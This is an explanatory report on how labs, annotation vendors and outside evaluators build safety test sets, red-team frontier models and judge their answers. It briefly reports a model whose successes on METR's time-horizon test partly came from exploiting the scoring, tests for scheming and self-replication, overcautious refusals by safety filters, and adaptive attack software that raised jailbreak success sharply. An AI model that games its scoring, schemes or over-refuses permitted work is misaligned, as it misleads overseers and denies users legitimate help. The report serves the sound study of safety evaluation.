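# Human annotation and external vendors in the safety testing of frontier AI models

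## What do annotators and outside evaluators do in a lab's safety testing?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs or developers. They test each model before release to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it refuses the requests it should refuse. They publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included one as an appendix. System cards have grown since then. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests tied to the company's risk policies, tests of cybersecurity skill, and assessments of the model's alignment and welfare.

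People outside the lab do much of the work behind these documents. Some are annotators, paid by companies to write test prompts for a model or judge its answers. Annotation vendors recruit and manage them. Others belong to organisations that design and run their own tests.

A safety test starts from a harm policy, the written rules that define which outputs are violations. A test case is a prompt, conversation or task given to the model, together with a rule for judging the result. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer breaks the policy. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) describes a set of 600 test cases about elections, made up of 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. The set includes legitimate requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model Anthropic released in October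 2026, had a violation rate of zero on the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones.

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, called "red" because it represented the Soviet Union (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer security specialists borrowed the term and AI developers adopted it from them, though Gillespie and colleagues find its meaning in AI still fuzzy.

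When a model refuses a question about viruses, the tester learns about its safeguards but not about the knowledge behind them. Labs therefore make helpful-only models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for access to such a model alongside the version that the public will get. AISI also uses automated graders heavily. These are models that judge another model's answers in place of a person. AISI's experts write a rubric, the list of criteria for a good answer, and its staff calibrate the grader against scores from human experts.

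Organised work of this kind is only a few years old. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all from the task platform Mechanical Turk, make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from its models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, and its March 2023 system card put their number at more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and nuclear risk. For the same card, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not. In November 2023 Scale AI, which supplied data to makers of self-driving cars and language models, opened its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, which it described as a research effort in evaluation and red teaming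 (Scale AI, *SEAL*, 2023). The company has since expanded the lab into a larger unit (Liu, *Introducing Scale Labs*, 2026).

### Training, measuring and checking the grader

An annotator might read two answers and mark the more harmful one. The lab can use that mark to train the model to avoid such answers, or include it in a score that measures the model, in which case the model should never be trained on it. The lab can also use the mark to check an automated grader, by comparing the grader's ratings with the annotator's on the same answers and revising the grader if they disagree too often.

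The 2022 experiment at Anthropic used the same crowdworkers' judgments for both training and testing. At every turn of a conversation, the crowdworker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers, and then used that model to build safer versions of the assistant. At the end of the conversation, the same worker rated how far the attack had succeeded, from 0 to 4, and the average ratings measured how well each version resisted. Ganguli and colleagues also used the preference model as a second measure of attack success. Two of the four types of assistant had been built to score well on that model, so their good scores partly reflected how they were built, and the workers' own ratings are better evidence of how well they resisted attacks.

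A vendor with a trained workforce can sell all of this. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* lists human-generated data and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), automated evaluation, and expert red teaming among its services. In the loop it describes, red teamers elicit bad behaviour, the vendor catalogues it and adds it to a test set, and further tuning corrects it. The 2023 plans for Scale's laboratory also included automated raters trained on data from the company's own operation. Using one vendor for several jobs appeals to a lab because annotators who already know its harm policy do not have to learn it again.

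Contamination can make a safety test's score misleading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as test tasks, their answers or close variants appearing in the training data or being discoverable during the test. Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 test prompts. The lab tunes the model on correct answers to those 30, runs the set again and finds no failures. The second score doesn't show whether the model became safer or only learned those 30 prompts, and users will phrase their requests differently. The usual remedy is to keep a set of test cases out of training.

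Even careful developers can lose track of which test items they have trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A correction stated that it had also trained on the public test items, and that the reported scores came from a semi-private set it had not used in training. ARC-AGI-1 measures reasoning rather than safety, but the same mistake could happen with a safety benchmark. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), which announced public rankings of models, promised private datasets "that can't be gamed". Scale also sells training data, so that promise depends on how well it keeps the two businesses separate.

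### The groups of outsiders

Annotation vendors supply prompts, labels, ratings and catalogued failures in bulk, mostly following their customers' rules. Scale wrote in 2023 that AI companies typically set their safety guidelines in-house and that Scale's experts then apply them.

Specialist evaluators choose their own methods and deliver a finding, normally in a report. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete on its own at a set reliability. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, Irregular tests offensive cyber skills, and SecureBio tests knowledge of virology. Interpreting the results is as valuable as running the tests. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting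 the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Government institutes do similar work and can draw on secret knowledge of threats that private firms lack. The main ones are AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Anthropic's transparency page now lists under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI has described a pilot scheme with tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work and some expert red teaming. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of full red teaming, possibly including trials with human participants. AISI reports its findings to the developer and to its own government. It does not certify models as safe because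 it considers the science too young for that. CAISI's work can continue after a model's release. OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and CAISI later red-teamed the released version.

Labs also recruit experts individually. OpenAI (2025) describes a standing Red Teaming Network of individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each red teamer submits a record of what they tried. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, this record usually includes the prompt and output, the category of harm, a risk level, and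 notes on how the red teamer chose that level. The choice of experts affects which risks are found. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about.

Bounty participants are members of the public who look for faults in return for a prize or payment. They report individual faults, which helps the lab make repairs but is a poor basis for measurement because the lab rarely knows how many attempts failed. Volunteer events are similar. Gillespie and colleagues report that over 2,000 volunteers at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content.

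The groups overlap. Scale AI provided the evaluation platform for the DEF CON event and later announced that it would serve as an independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

### How OpenAI divides its outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts its third-party assessments into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

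In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusion about a capability or risk. Such teams tested GPT-5 for scheming and for its ability to carry out long autonomous tasks, plan laboratory work and conduct offensive cybersecurity operations. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, in some cases without safety mitigations, and let several teams read the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer.

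In a methodology review, outside evaluators examine the lab's own experiments. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know whether a malicious actor could train the model to a high level of biological or cyber capability, and it ran that training itself because few outsiders have the equipment. The reviewers studied the method and results over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Such a review can expose a flaw in an experiment, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that the lab never thought to test for.

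In subject-matter probing, experts try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a structured survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biologists and other specialists a helpful-only model, let them devise their own scenarios, and asked how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. No novice took part, so the answers are informed estimates. AISI's human uplift studies measure this help directly by comparing how people perform a task with AI and with existing tools such as internet search, but the studies are slow and AISI cannot run them for every risk.

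OpenAI excludes red teaming from this scheme because it sees the purpose of red teaming as stress-testing safeguards and supplying data for new evaluations. The scheme does not include annotation vendors either.

### One release, from harm policy to system card

Lab staff write the harm policy, which for Claude Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's Usage Policy. Outsiders influence the policy indirectly. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when a red teamer at OpenAI reports an example that no rule covers, the company has to decide whether to write a new rule or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

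The next step is to build the test set, which lab staff usually design. Annotators and experts contribute prompts, and models generate more from them. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate prompts using those from its red teamers as seeds. Anthropic based the 600 requests in its election test on patterns in real use. To test longer conversations, it has another model play the user, following instructions from the company's policy experts.

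The lab's engineers then collect the model's answers. They test the model in more than one setting, such as with and without the consumer product's standing instructions, and repeat prompts because answers vary. Haiku 5.5 received each of 61 harmful coding requests ten times and refused in 84.3% of the 610 attempts.

Judging a model's answers once took many human hours. For GPT-4, OpenAI combined classifiers with human analysis. Anthropic now uses other models for much of this work. When it tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a Claude model graded the answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. People still write the criteria and check the grading model.

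Outside testing runs alongside or shortly after the lab's own, and its extent depends on the model. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's resistance to hidden malicious instructions using a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan had built with the British and American institutes. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, down from 83.2% for the previous Haiku. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without trials involving human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Leading models get more attention. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but it is not the version the public will use.

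The lab's leadership makes the release decision. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones, and released it with safeguards suited to that risk. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, argue that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company.

Finally, the lab writes the system card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has introductory sections on crowd workers and on external testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to include.

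## How is a set of safety test cases written?

The violation rates in a system card depend on the prompts used to measure them. A harm policy is too general to test directly, since a rule against helping people commit crimes could cover anything from shoplifting to terrorism. Designers therefore divide the policy into categories, decide how many prompts each category needs, and find people to write them. They then check the prompts, discard the bad ones, and usually keep part of the set secret.

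### Categories and quotas

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit industry association MLCommons, tests whether general-purpose chatbots resist requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines what counts as a violation in each category. For example, an answer may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them, so a chatbot can give a history of a terrorist attack but not a plan for one. Whether some categories apply depends on the product. A company using the standard can leave out the sexual content category, for instance, because an adult fiction service may want content that a children's app must block.

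Categories built for one kind of product may not fit another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions from retrieved documents, adapts AILuminate's list into 20 subcategories. It drops several categories, including privacy and intellectual property, because they did not suit questions about public Wikipedia pages. Other gaps appear only once people start writing prompts. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) describes a Chinese-language set in which 85 self-harm prompts were placed under "Other" because they disguised their meaning in ways that fitted none of the named types.

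The next decision is how many prompts to write for each category, language and type of user. AILuminate has two English sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 per category. It also divides the prompts between two types of user, neither of them an expert attacker. "Naive" users ask outright for something harmful, while "knowledgeable" users know a little about AI safeguards and give a misleading reason for asking.

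The mix of simple and adversarial requests can greatly change a model's overall violation rate. When MLCommons advertised for prompt suppliers in 2024, it wanted about 80% simple requests and 20% adversarial ones, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. The final specification required an even split. Suppose a model breaks the policy on 1% of simple requests and 10% of adversarial ones. Its violation rate would be 2.8% on the first mix and 5.5% on the second.

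Without quotas, some subjects get far more attention than others. *ASTRAL* (2025) cites evidence that existing safety sets have fewer prompts about political beliefs than about sexually explicit content. It presents a program that uses a language model to generate prompts for every combination of subject, writing style and manner of persuasion. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Twelve categories, four languages and two types of user make 96 combinations, or 9,600 prompts at 100 each. Adding five age groups raises the total to 48,000. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), an account of red teaming at Google DeepMind, makes this point but adds that designers can use fewer prompts if they do not expect the new factor to interact with the others.

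### Finding writers and drafting the prompts

Anthropic's 2022 experiment left most of these choices to its crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues gave them a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, stick to one subject in each conversation and describe their plan before starting. Workers could avoid subjects they found too disturbing, which protected them but may have left gaps in the data. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the nearly 39,000 attempts, so the set mostly reflects their ideas, and Anthropic did not know what expertise they had. Nearly half the attempts targeted a single model because the researchers needed training data from it.

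Google DeepMind tried a more structured approach with STAR. Its 225 red teamers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024. A program wrote separate instructions for each conversation. The red teamer chose the topic, and the instructions specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group.

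Weidinger and colleagues then sorted conversations from STAR, from Anthropic's experiment and from the 2023 DEF CON event by subject. STAR's most common subjects were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, much as the instructions intended. Anthropic's workers concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, sexually explicit stories and crime, while many DEF CON volunteers tried to obtain passwords and personal data. The open-ended projects did not cover a wider range of subjects than STAR, so the freedom they gave people seems to have had little benefit. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and some of the differences may come from the projects' different models and aims.

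STAR also tested whether people write better attacks about their own demographic group, whose stereotypes they might know best. Members of the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Group membership did affect how people judged the model's answers. Recruiting by group was also harder, and Google DeepMind could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as its plan required, which reduced coverage of those groups.

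MLCommons bought its prompts from companies. More than 25 organisations came forward or were already in contact with MLCommons. It invited six of them to submit full proposals, which six MLCommons members scored on criteria including method, previous work and cost. After second interviews, it chose three main suppliers, each of which provided roughly a third of the prompts. The prompts had to be new, and suppliers had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of them. MLCommons owned the results, and its contracts barred the suppliers from licensing the same data to anyone else.

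Ghosh and colleagues do not name the three companies, but one annotation vendor, Toloka, describes its work on the benchmark in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. Toloka says it had six weeks to deliver 12,000 prompts in English, with French translations. Experts first wrote 200 prompts as examples. Toloka divided the 12 categories into 375 subcategories and devised a situation for each type of user. A language model then generated prompts in bulk from the experts' examples, and trained reviewers accepted, improved or rejected them. If Toloka's account is accurate, Ghosh and colleagues' description of AILuminate's prompts as "human-created" is too strong for at least part of the set.

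Some subjects need writers with more specialised knowledge. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* acknowledges that its main suppliers had written their Hindi prompts using machine translation and a layperson's understanding of Indian culture. MLCommons therefore commissioned an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write new prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers, and drew on examples of hate speech it had collected for a browser tool. It produced 1,000 prompts in each category, which MLCommons added to its Hindi benchmark. Translation alone would probably have missed many of them, since an insult that is obvious to Hindi speakers may have no English original.

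The more recent *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) measures the effects of language and culture separately. It contains 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, covering threats such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and leaks of sensitive information. Each task is in English or Korean and has an American or Korean setting. If a model is less safe when answering in Korean about Korea, researchers can check whether the language or the setting is responsible. Each task has its own rubric of up to seven yes-or-no questions, about six on average, so the writers have to decide what a harmful answer would contain before they see any answers.

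Most of these sets consist of single prompts, which are easier to reuse than conversations. The tester can send the same prompt to every model and compare the answers. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so a script written for one model may make no sense with another. To test with conversations, the tester has to set the earlier messages in advance, hire people to talk to each model, or have another model play the user. STAR paid for live conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. AILuminate uses only single prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that it misses dangers that emerge gradually.

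### Harmless prompts that look harmful

AILuminate's score counts only answers that break the policy. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning their models to refuse whole subjects and may exclude those that do. But to catch needless refusals, a test set needs to include legitimate requests, like the 300 in Anthropic's election test.

Good harmless test cases share words or subject matter with harmful requests, since almost any model answers ordinary questions about cooking or travel. For example, a question about how banks detect money laundering could accompany one about how to launder money. ROK-FORTRESS pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one of this kind. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses sets of three prompts on the same subject, of which one is harmless, one is malicious and one could be either. Because the subject stays the same, a change in the model's behaviour is more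 likely to be a response to the user's purpose.

Researchers can also combine separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses two collections of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones, some of which include innocent requests that contain alarming words. This is quicker than writing pairs, but the harmful and harmless prompts may then differ in length, style or subject as well as in intent.

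In some fields, only a specialist can tell routine requests from dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that a model should treat as dangerous. In tests on several models, most refusals came from the provider's safety filter, which blocked the request before the model could decline it. A lab that wants fewer needless refusals has to know whether the filter or the model is responsible, because retraining the model won't fix an overcautious filter.

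### Review and duplicates

A second person should check each prompt, since writers misread instructions and put prompts in the wrong category. OpenSafeIntent recruited four computer science students to check, among other things, that each prompt sounded like something a person would write, that all three versions concerned the same subject, and that the malicious version was malicious. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test set about harms to disabled people, four annotators independently rated all 175 prompts on seven criteria, including severity. The annotators had experience in red teaming or accessibility work, and between them they had experience of conditions including impaired mobility and low vision.

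Large sets get lighter checks. Fifteen volunteers judged the realism of AILuminate's prompts, each reading 30 to 50 across four languages, so they covered at most 750 prompts from a collection with 24,000 in English alone. At the other extreme, a single annotator wrote every prompt in the Chinese-language set in *Beyond English and Evasion*, and the main annotator was an undergraduate studying communication. The paper acknowledges that one person may not know how people from other regions and generations write.

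Review matters most when a project rewards people for volume. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes a GSMA-supported competition in which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks in African languages and mixtures of languages. About one in ten (4,216) passed checks for quality, diversity and reproducibility.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to find. A common method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a program can flag pairs whose numbers are very close. If it flags too few pairs, the set keeps many versions of one idea, but flagging too many can remove variations that matter, since a model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. AILuminate's suppliers could write variants of an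 original prompt as long as they were not essentially the same, and MLCommons mapped the embeddings to see whether different suppliers had covered different content.

Rephrasing the same requests many times makes a set look more thorough than it is. Someone who writes 500 requests and rephrases each in 20 ways has 10,000 prompts but only 500 ideas. The AILuminate team listed this as one of the ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and suggested counting the original prompts as well as the total. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the list came from problems found while making an earlier version of the benchmark, which the team feared would give people a false sense of safety.

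### Keeping prompts secret and replacing them

Developers need to see some prompts to understand what a test measures, but a test soon becomes useless if everyone can study all its prompts. MLCommons commissioned more than twice as many prompts as it needed and randomly drew a practice set and an official set from them. Developers can use the practice set to find faults. A tenth of it, 1,200 prompts, is public, and the rest is available on request. The official set, which determines the grades, is confidential. Because the sets were drawn at random from the same prompts, a model should score about equally well on both. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had trained on it or on something very similar.

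Testers can't keep their prompts fully secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because they have to send the prompts there and the developer could record them. The AILuminate team lists this as a possible failure of its benchmark. One remedy is for the developer's engineers to confirm that they will not keep the prompts, but outsiders have little way of checking.

Prompts therefore need replacing. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to swap into the official set, and watches for signs that models are doing better on old prompts than on new ones. Developers who publish results from a retired version of the benchmark must label them obsolete. The benchmark has also grown into a family of tests that includes French, Chinese and images, with 59,624 test prompts in all, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Replacing prompts makes progress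 harder to track, since a model may score worse on a new version only because the prompts are harder. Running an older model on both versions can show whether they differ in difficulty.

### How much a clean score proves

Claude Haiku 5.5 violated Anthropic's policy on none of the 300 harmful requests in its election test, but its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. When a test finds no violations, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, here 3/300.

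A model that produces no violations on 300 prompts could still have a true violation rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 violations in a million such requests. AILuminate's top grade requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a violation. The official set of 12,000 prompts is large enough, but a single category has only 1,000, so a result with no violations in that category is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. DisaBench sets a minimum of ten prompts per category, and no violations on ten prompts would be compatible with a true rate of about 26%.

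The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which they aren't in a padded set. If 300 prompts are 30 ideas in ten versions each, and the model treats all versions of an idea alike, the upper bound is closer to 10%. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect, because it measures how consistently the model answers that question but gives little information about how it answers others. The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every violation. Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by AILuminate's automated grader are currently the benchmark's largest source of error.

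The way designers choose prompts can distort a score even more than a small sample does. As models improve, most prompts stop producing violations, and designers may be tempted to keep only those that made an earlier model fail. Suppose a lab starts with 10,000 prompts and its old model violates the policy on 200 of them, a rate of 2%. The lab keeps only those 200 and tests a new model, which fails on 40, so the reported violation rate is 20%. If the new model would also have failed on 30 of the 9,800 discarded prompts, its rate on the original collection would be 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. The new model is safer than the old one, but a reader who compares 20% with 2% would conclude that it is less safe.

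Another flaw of the smaller set is that the old model failed some of the 200 prompts by bad luck, because models' answers vary between attempts. If the lab ran the unchanged model on them again, it would probably fail fewer than 200. A lab that made a small adjustment between the two runs could mistake this drop for progress. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing new models. To estimate a failure rate, the lab also needs a random sample from the original collection, and it should report the two results separately.

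Even 0.7% would not be the rate in ordinary use, because every prompt in the collection asks for something harmful. If one conversation in a thousand contained such a request, violations would occur in about seven conversations per million. Only the developer is likely to know how common these requests are. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval used software to revise prompts in response to a model's answers, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how a model would respond to such a persistent attacker.

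### Crowdworkers, experts and models as writers

Crowdworkers are cheap and, in principle, bring many people's ideas. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. STAR's conversations were longer, taking red teamers about 12 minutes each, though Weidinger and colleagues say the detailed instructions themselves added no cost. But a large crowd does not guarantee variety, as the few prolific workers in Anthropic's experiment show. Crowdworkers also cannot be expected to know what would be dangerous in a virology laboratory.

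Experts can supply that knowledge, and people like those Tattle consulted know how abuse sounds in a particular place. Their time is limited, so the sets they write tend to be small. DisaBench deliberately chose careful annotation over more prompts. Small sets are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but the figures above show that they are poor evidence that a failure is rare.

Models can fill any quota quickly, and the human work shifts from writing to checking. However, models cover only the categories they are given. ASTRAL can produce a prompt for every combination on its list, but the 85 Chinese prompts under "Other" came from a person who knew expressions that the list had missed. Results may also be biased when the model being tested, or a closely related model, wrote the prompts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the candidate questions for RAG-Safety-Bench, and a newer Claude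 model might find them unusually easy or hard. The AILuminate team suggests comparing the scores of models that helped write prompts with those of models that did not, and removing the generated prompts if they give the first group an advantage.

None of these methods reliably reproduces what goes wrong in real use. Weidinger and colleagues compared the three red-teaming collections with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations were grouped under advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's conversations and around 0.5% of those from Anthropic and DEF CON. Part of the gap arises because users also complain about unhelpful answers and needless refusals, while red teamers look for broken rules. Still, the gap suggests that people who try to make a model misbehave miss much of what troubles its users.

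Prompts based on real use would be more realistic, but privacy makes them hard for outsiders to obtain. Ghosh and colleagues considered obtaining them almost impossible for AILuminate. Labs can study their own users' conversations, as Anthropic did when it designed its election test, so a lab's own test set may be more realistic than anything a vendor can write.

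## How are model answers judged, and how far do the judges agree?

After a model answers the test prompts, someone has to decide which answers break the harm policy. A plain refusal takes seconds to judge. Careful people disagree about harder cases, such as an answer that warns against an act and then explains part of it, or one that comforts a user in distress but never mentions a crisis line. Violations are now so rare on many tests that a few wrong verdicts can double or triple a model's measured violation rate.

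### Rubrics, labels and scales

The simplest method is to give annotators the harm policy and ask them to label each answer safe or unsafe. A rubric splits that judgement into smaller questions. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI test of how models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply points the user to a particular crisis service, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. The score is the combined weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. If a rubric had only three criteria, weighted 15, 10 and 5, a reply that met the first two would score 25 out of 30, or 83%.

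Detailed criteria can reveal failures that a single label would hide. Rein and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the model then missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Most of these replies contained nothing harmful, so an annotator choosing between safe and unsafe might well have labelled them safe.

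A yes-or-no label is easy to count, but it treats a mild insult and instructions for poisoning someone as equal violations. A severity scale records the difference, but people use scales differently, so one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. The lab also has to choose a cut-off before it can turn severity scores into a violation rate.

Many projects therefore collect both. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that pairs short questions with images and covers six Asian countries. Annotators look at the prompt and the model's answer, then complete a quality checklist. They then label the answer safe, unsafe or unsure, and rate the severity of any violation from 1 to 5. "Unsure" is only for answers that nobody could assess, and annotators must explain the choice in writing, which discourages them from using it to avoid hard cases.

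The annotators also give a separate judgment of whether the answer is culturally appropriate. For example, a model might approve of giving a clock as a present. This is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. Under the Pluralis rules, the answer is safe but inappropriate. With only one label, some annotators would probably have marked it safe and others unsafe because they interpreted the label differently.

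### Several judges per answer

Most annotation projects have three to five people rate each item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). With three annotators and two labels, one label always gets a majority. Pluralis uses the majority label for safety, and a reviewer reconciles the severity scores.

A project that uses three labels needs a rule for ties. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, uses the labels safe, sensitive and harmful. It labels an item "sensitive" if the annotators reach no majority, so that category includes both items that most annotators considered sensitive and items on which they split.

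Projects can check annotators by mixing in items whose correct label experts have already settled. An annotator who gets too many of these wrong needs more training or leaves the project. Because the correct labels must be beyond dispute, these items tend to be easy, and a person can pass them all and still be erratic on borderline cases. Projects can also check how fast annotators work and whether they keep giving the same label. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who rated one of their datasets, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

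Annotators can also pass difficult items to a senior reviewer who knows the policy well. For the same dataset, one of Google's in-house safety experts labelled each conversation and a pool of five experts verified the label. Escalation makes labels more consistent because they follow a few people's reading of the policy. Verification is weaker evidence than an independent rating, since a reviewer who sees a colleague's label may tend to accept it.

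A majority vote discards information because a 2–1 split and a unanimous verdict get the same label. A lab that stores all the votes instead can report, for example, that 4% of answers had a majority against them and another 6% had one vote against them. It can also compare votes between groups of annotators.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of answers that two judges label alike is a misleading measure of agreement when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each labelled 95% of answers safe at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them.

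Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two judges read 1,000 answers, each marks 5% as unsafe, and they agree on 94%. Their labels look like this:

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
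| **First judge: unsafe** | 20 | 30 |
| **First judge: safe** | 30 | 920 |

By chance, both judges would say unsafe in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and safe in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. It is this low despite 94% agreement because, as the table shows, each judge marked 50 answers unsafe but only 20 of those answers were the same. If each judge had marked half the answers unsafe, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

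Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who have both labelled every item. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two judges, when some judges skipped items, or when the labels form a scale on which confusing 1 with 5 is worse than confusing 4 with 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good, and an alpha below 0.67 means the labels are too unreliable to support conclusions. The usual labels for kappa call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These cut-offs are arbitrary, and most people would call a "fair" kappa poor.

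Kappa can also understate agreement. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports an extreme case. Expert reviewers judged whether answers were free of invented facts and gave the same verdict on 74% of them, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was negative. Nearly all the answers were free of invented facts, so the agreement expected by chance was very high, and a few disagreements were enough to bring the observed agreement below it. The figure was also less stable because only 82 answers had more than one reviewer.

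Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that doesn't rise when one label dominates. For the two judges in the table, AC1 is about 0.93. That accurately describes their overall agreement, but it could reassure a reader who cares mainly about the unsafe answers, where they agreed much less. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. The full table of counts would be better than any of these figures and would take little more space.

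### How judging errors distort a low violation rate

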